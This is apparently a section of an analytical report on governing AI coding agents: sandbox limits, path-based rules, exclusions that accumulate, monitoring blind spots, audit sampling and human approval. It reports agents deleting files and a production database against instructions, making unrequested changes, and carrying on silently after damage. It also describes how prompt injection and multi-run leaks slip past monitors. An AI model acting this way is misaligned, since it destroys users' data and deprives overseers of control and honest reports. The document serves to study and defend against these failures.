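A sandbox that works as intended can still let an agent damage the project it is working on. In more than half of the cases of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the damage was confined to the project folder, where a coding agent normally needs write access. In 76 of the paper's 290 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

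*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measures smaller overreach in coding agents that appear to complete their tasks. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. They altered the environment in up to 53% of system tasks, for instance by installing software. These are the highest rates in the tests, not averages, and an extra installation is often harmless. But a company that checks only whether the task was completed would miss all of these changes.

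Of the 72 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. The paper collected 253 reports of agent incidents and rebuilt 96 of them offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

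One of these incidents was the July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. In the rebuilt version, the project's tests use the production database. Current models wiped its data in about half of the sessions, and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. Software that looks for hostile instructions wouldn't catch such a case, because there are none. Incidents that reach the news aren't a random sample, so 62 out of 72 shouldn't be read as a general rate.

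The obvious remedy is to keep production credentials away from the agent, but then it can't do any work that needs live data. Wang and colleagues also tried following each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. The warning reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm rates stayed between 83% and 98%. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and anyone who knew that the tests used the production database could have changed the tests instead.

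An agent can also misuse data it is allowed to read. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that even a cooperative agent may carry a sensitive value from one tool into another. The risk is greatest when the agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these helps, but an agent that reads customer records and incoming complaints can't send replies if it loses outside communication.

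### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

A rule that checks single actions can allow a database read and then allow an email to an outside address, even if the email contains what the agent has just read. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take account of the whole path instead. They write such a rule as

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ),

the probability that the next step *s* breaks the rule, given the agent *A*, the path *P* it has taken so far, and a shared record Σ of what other agents have done. An ordinary access rule ignores *P* and Σ.

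For most rules, the system can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, instead of rereading the whole history at every step. A rule about outgoing messages might divide that value by the top of the scale. If the most sensitive data an agent has read is rated 3 out of 5, any email it tries to send would score 0.6, and a company could hold any message that scores above 0.5.

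When several agents draw on the same permission, they need a shared record of its use. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent hands the job to two helpers and lets each buy one, so together they buy two even though each stays within its limit. The rule that delegated authority can only shrink doesn't prevent this, because neither helper has more authority than the original agent. To prevent it, a helper has to reserve the item before buying it, and the system has to check the limit and make the reservation in a single step. If a purchase then times out, the system must keep the reservation until it finds out whether the purchase went through, which can hold up the task.

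Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested an agent on a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. In 22 of 60 runs, disclosures that were each allowed added up to more than the limit. Checking every action against the agent's stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. With a guard that kept a running total, no run exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so a company's need for one depends partly on which model it uses.

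Some violations don't show up even in a complete record of one run. Suppose an assistant may tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers slot 10 when the user has an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when the user has a confidential interview. Only comparing the two runs shows that the confidential reason affected the offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this kind, because each run on its own complies with the rule.

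Using a better model doesn't solve this. Eight of the nine models that judged the example step by step never blocked it in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times. When given both runs together, eight models flagged every trial and the other flagged 17. Comparing runs takes extra computing. A fix that needs less computing is to show the assistant only which slots are free, as long as it doesn't need the rest of the calendar to do the job well.

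Rules about sequences are common in ordinary software work. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 1,361 rules in the instructions that 64 popular projects give to coding agents. Of these, 16% required tracking more than one event, such as running the tests before committing a change, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. Many of these rules concern tidy workflow more than safety.

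The ActPlane system enforces such rules in the operating system, which slowed agents by only 1.9%. Writing the rules is probably a bigger burden than the slowdown, because 95% of rules that span several events depend on knowledge of the project or task. ActPlane lets the agent fill in the details, but the agent can't weaken rules set at a higher level.

Rules also interfere with one another as they multiply. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from separate rules as

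1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

If ten rules each give an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined score is 40%, which might stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and Khan recommend running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have done. Their paper contains no experiment, and they work for a company that is developing such a system, so how well it works in practice is an open question.

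### Exceptions that nobody removes

Every restriction eventually blocks something useful, and the quickest fix is to add an exception. Security teams do this with detection rules, adding exclusions for situations that should no longer trigger an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (August 2026) tracks these exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use.

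Over 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. About half of the withdrawals came within six months, and hardly any came after two years.

Exclusions on rules that were the only protection against some kind of attack lasted about as long as exclusions on rules backed up by other rules, although the first group contained only 71 exclusions. Nearly two-thirds of the exclusions based on file paths were loose enough for a program without special privileges to qualify. A script found added exclusions by comparing versions of each rule. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and 83% of the additions the researcher could judge were real.

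The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that alerts prompt people to review a rule, and an exclusion removes the alert. Agent permissions have the same problem, because once a user has clicked "don't ask again", no further prompt leads them to reconsider. Somebody fixes an overly narrow permission the same day because it makes a task fail, but an overly broad one causes no trouble until something goes badly wrong.

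Permissions for agents may well pile up more slowly than SigmaHQ's exclusions. SigmaHQ's maintainers write rules for organisations they can't see, so they often can't know whether anyone still needs an exclusion. A developer usually knows which tools a project uses, and many permissions become irrelevant when the project ends. Auto mode also ignores the broadest allow-rules. But a permission lets a harmful action happen, while an exclusion only hides it. UpGuard's count of public settings files was a snapshot, so it can't show how long each rule lasted. Researchers could use the version history of such files to find out.

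One remedy is to give each rule an expiry date. If a developer adds two rules a month and they last as long as SigmaHQ's exclusions, more than 60 of the 72 rules will still be in force after three years. If each rule expires after 30 days, about two will remain, plus any the developer has renewed. However, developers would get renewal prompts every month, which they may approve by reflex like any other prompt. Removing only the rules that have gone unused for a month would avoid most of these prompts. For exceptions that already exist, *The Exclusion Ratchet* recommends starting with those that are both broad and easy to qualify for, which made up 12% of the path-based exceptions in SigmaHQ.

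### What monitoring tools can't see

Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears from the outside as a single process, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. An attacker can use the time before anyone checks the logs, and the attacker at the supercomputing centre took advantage of a delay of about three and a half hours.

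Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. If hostile text in a tool's output persuades an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model reads them, which slows the agent down and still misses some attacks. Keeping logs is also risky because they can contain the sensitive data the rules are meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest making the record of decisions widely available and controlling access to the contents more strictly. An auditor with only the record of decisions could see that an agent sent an email but could not judge whether it should have.

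Monitoring that looks for harm also misses cases where luck prevented it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approvals on computers that held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables in production. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and planned to rebuild, so the company recorded no security incident. But nothing in the setup distinguished temporary tables from critical ones, so an agent working on another task could have deleted a critical table. This is a single anonymised account, so it can't show how common such near misses are.

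### Auditing a sample of restricted actions

Restricting an agent's actions instead of reviewing them can also remove the person who would have noticed that the agent had misunderstood the job. Suppose the billing agent starts building a new refund system instead of correcting the duplicate charges. All its edits are in the project folder and all its tests run in the sandbox, so the restrictions don't stop it. A developer answering approval prompts might have questioned the file names after ten minutes, but with restriction alone, nobody finds out until the work is finished.

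A company can recover some of this by having people examine a random sample of restricted actions afterwards. If a share *p* of actions is harmful and the auditor recognises a share *r* of the harmful ones, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 / (*p* × *r*).

| Share of actions that are harmful | Sample needed with a perfect auditor | Sample needed if the auditor recognises 60% |
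|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

Reviewing 3,000 actions at two minutes each takes 100 hours, but a small sample gives much weaker evidence that failures are rare. Pandey and colleagues found no leaks in 80 runs of a scheduling test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and calculated that the true leak rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

Sampling also measures harm more than it prevents it. If auditors check 2% of actions, they miss 98% of the harmful ones and see the rest too late to stop them. They can still discover a gap in the restrictions before it causes many more losses.

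Auditors can find more harmful actions in the same hours if the company samples the most suspicious actions more heavily. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags a tenth of all actions that contains 80% of the harmful ones. Then 0.8% of the flagged actions are harmful, so an auditor who recognizes every harmful action needs to review about 375 flagged actions, instead of 3,000 chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The company still needs to review a small random sample of the unflagged actions to see what the detector misses.

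Auditors should also review whole tasks, because they can rarely spot a wrong goal or a harmful sequence from a single action. If one task in 100 has gone wrong, a random sample of 300 will probably include at least one of the failures, although each task takes longer to read than a single action. Auditors should count near misses too, which are probably more common than actual harm and so can be found with smaller samples. Permissions don't need sampling, since software can list every agent that holds a production credential. That check would have found the problem on the three developers' computers before any agent deleted a table.

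### The case for asking a person

The best argument for keeping escalation is that a person may know something that can't be written into a boundary. Most of the real incidents Wang and colleagues collected came from ordinary hazards, and a database's owner, for example, often knows that the tests use it. In the rebuilt incidents, requiring the user's confirmation eliminated the harm for all five models. Kaptein and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of approvals, but they accept that a person who sees what led up to an action can exercise judgement that no rule can reproduce.

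A restriction can also fail for every action at once. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions in a year. A reviewer who catches 60% lets 400 through, but one at a time, and each is a chance to notice that something is wrong. If someone has left a live password in the sandbox, the restriction may stop none of the 1,000 until someone finds the mistake. A company that relies only on restriction depends on people configuring it correctly, and much of this section describes such people making mistakes, including specialists at Anthropic.

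The usual reply is that this argument assumes the boundary fails while the reviewer pays attention. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test, the reviewer in the example would let 864 of the 1,000 harmful actions through. The rate was even lower late in a session. The rebuilt incidents ran offline, so confirmation presumably succeeds there only if the user refuses the harmful step. Kaptein and colleagues add that the violation may already have happened by the time a request reaches the reviewer, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the request through a series of harmless-looking steps.

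The arguments for human review and for sandboxing are each right about different requests. A sandbox can't replace an engineer's knowledge of their own database, but asking that engineer to review a fiftieth routine request in one afternoon adds very little protection.

In the Replit case, the user had asked for a say over every change and didn't get it, so software outside the model has to enforce the pause for approval. A useful approval request would also have to explain that running the tests will erase the production database, because the command shows only that tests will run. Wang and colleagues found that warnings of this sort work on models, but they didn't test them on tired people.
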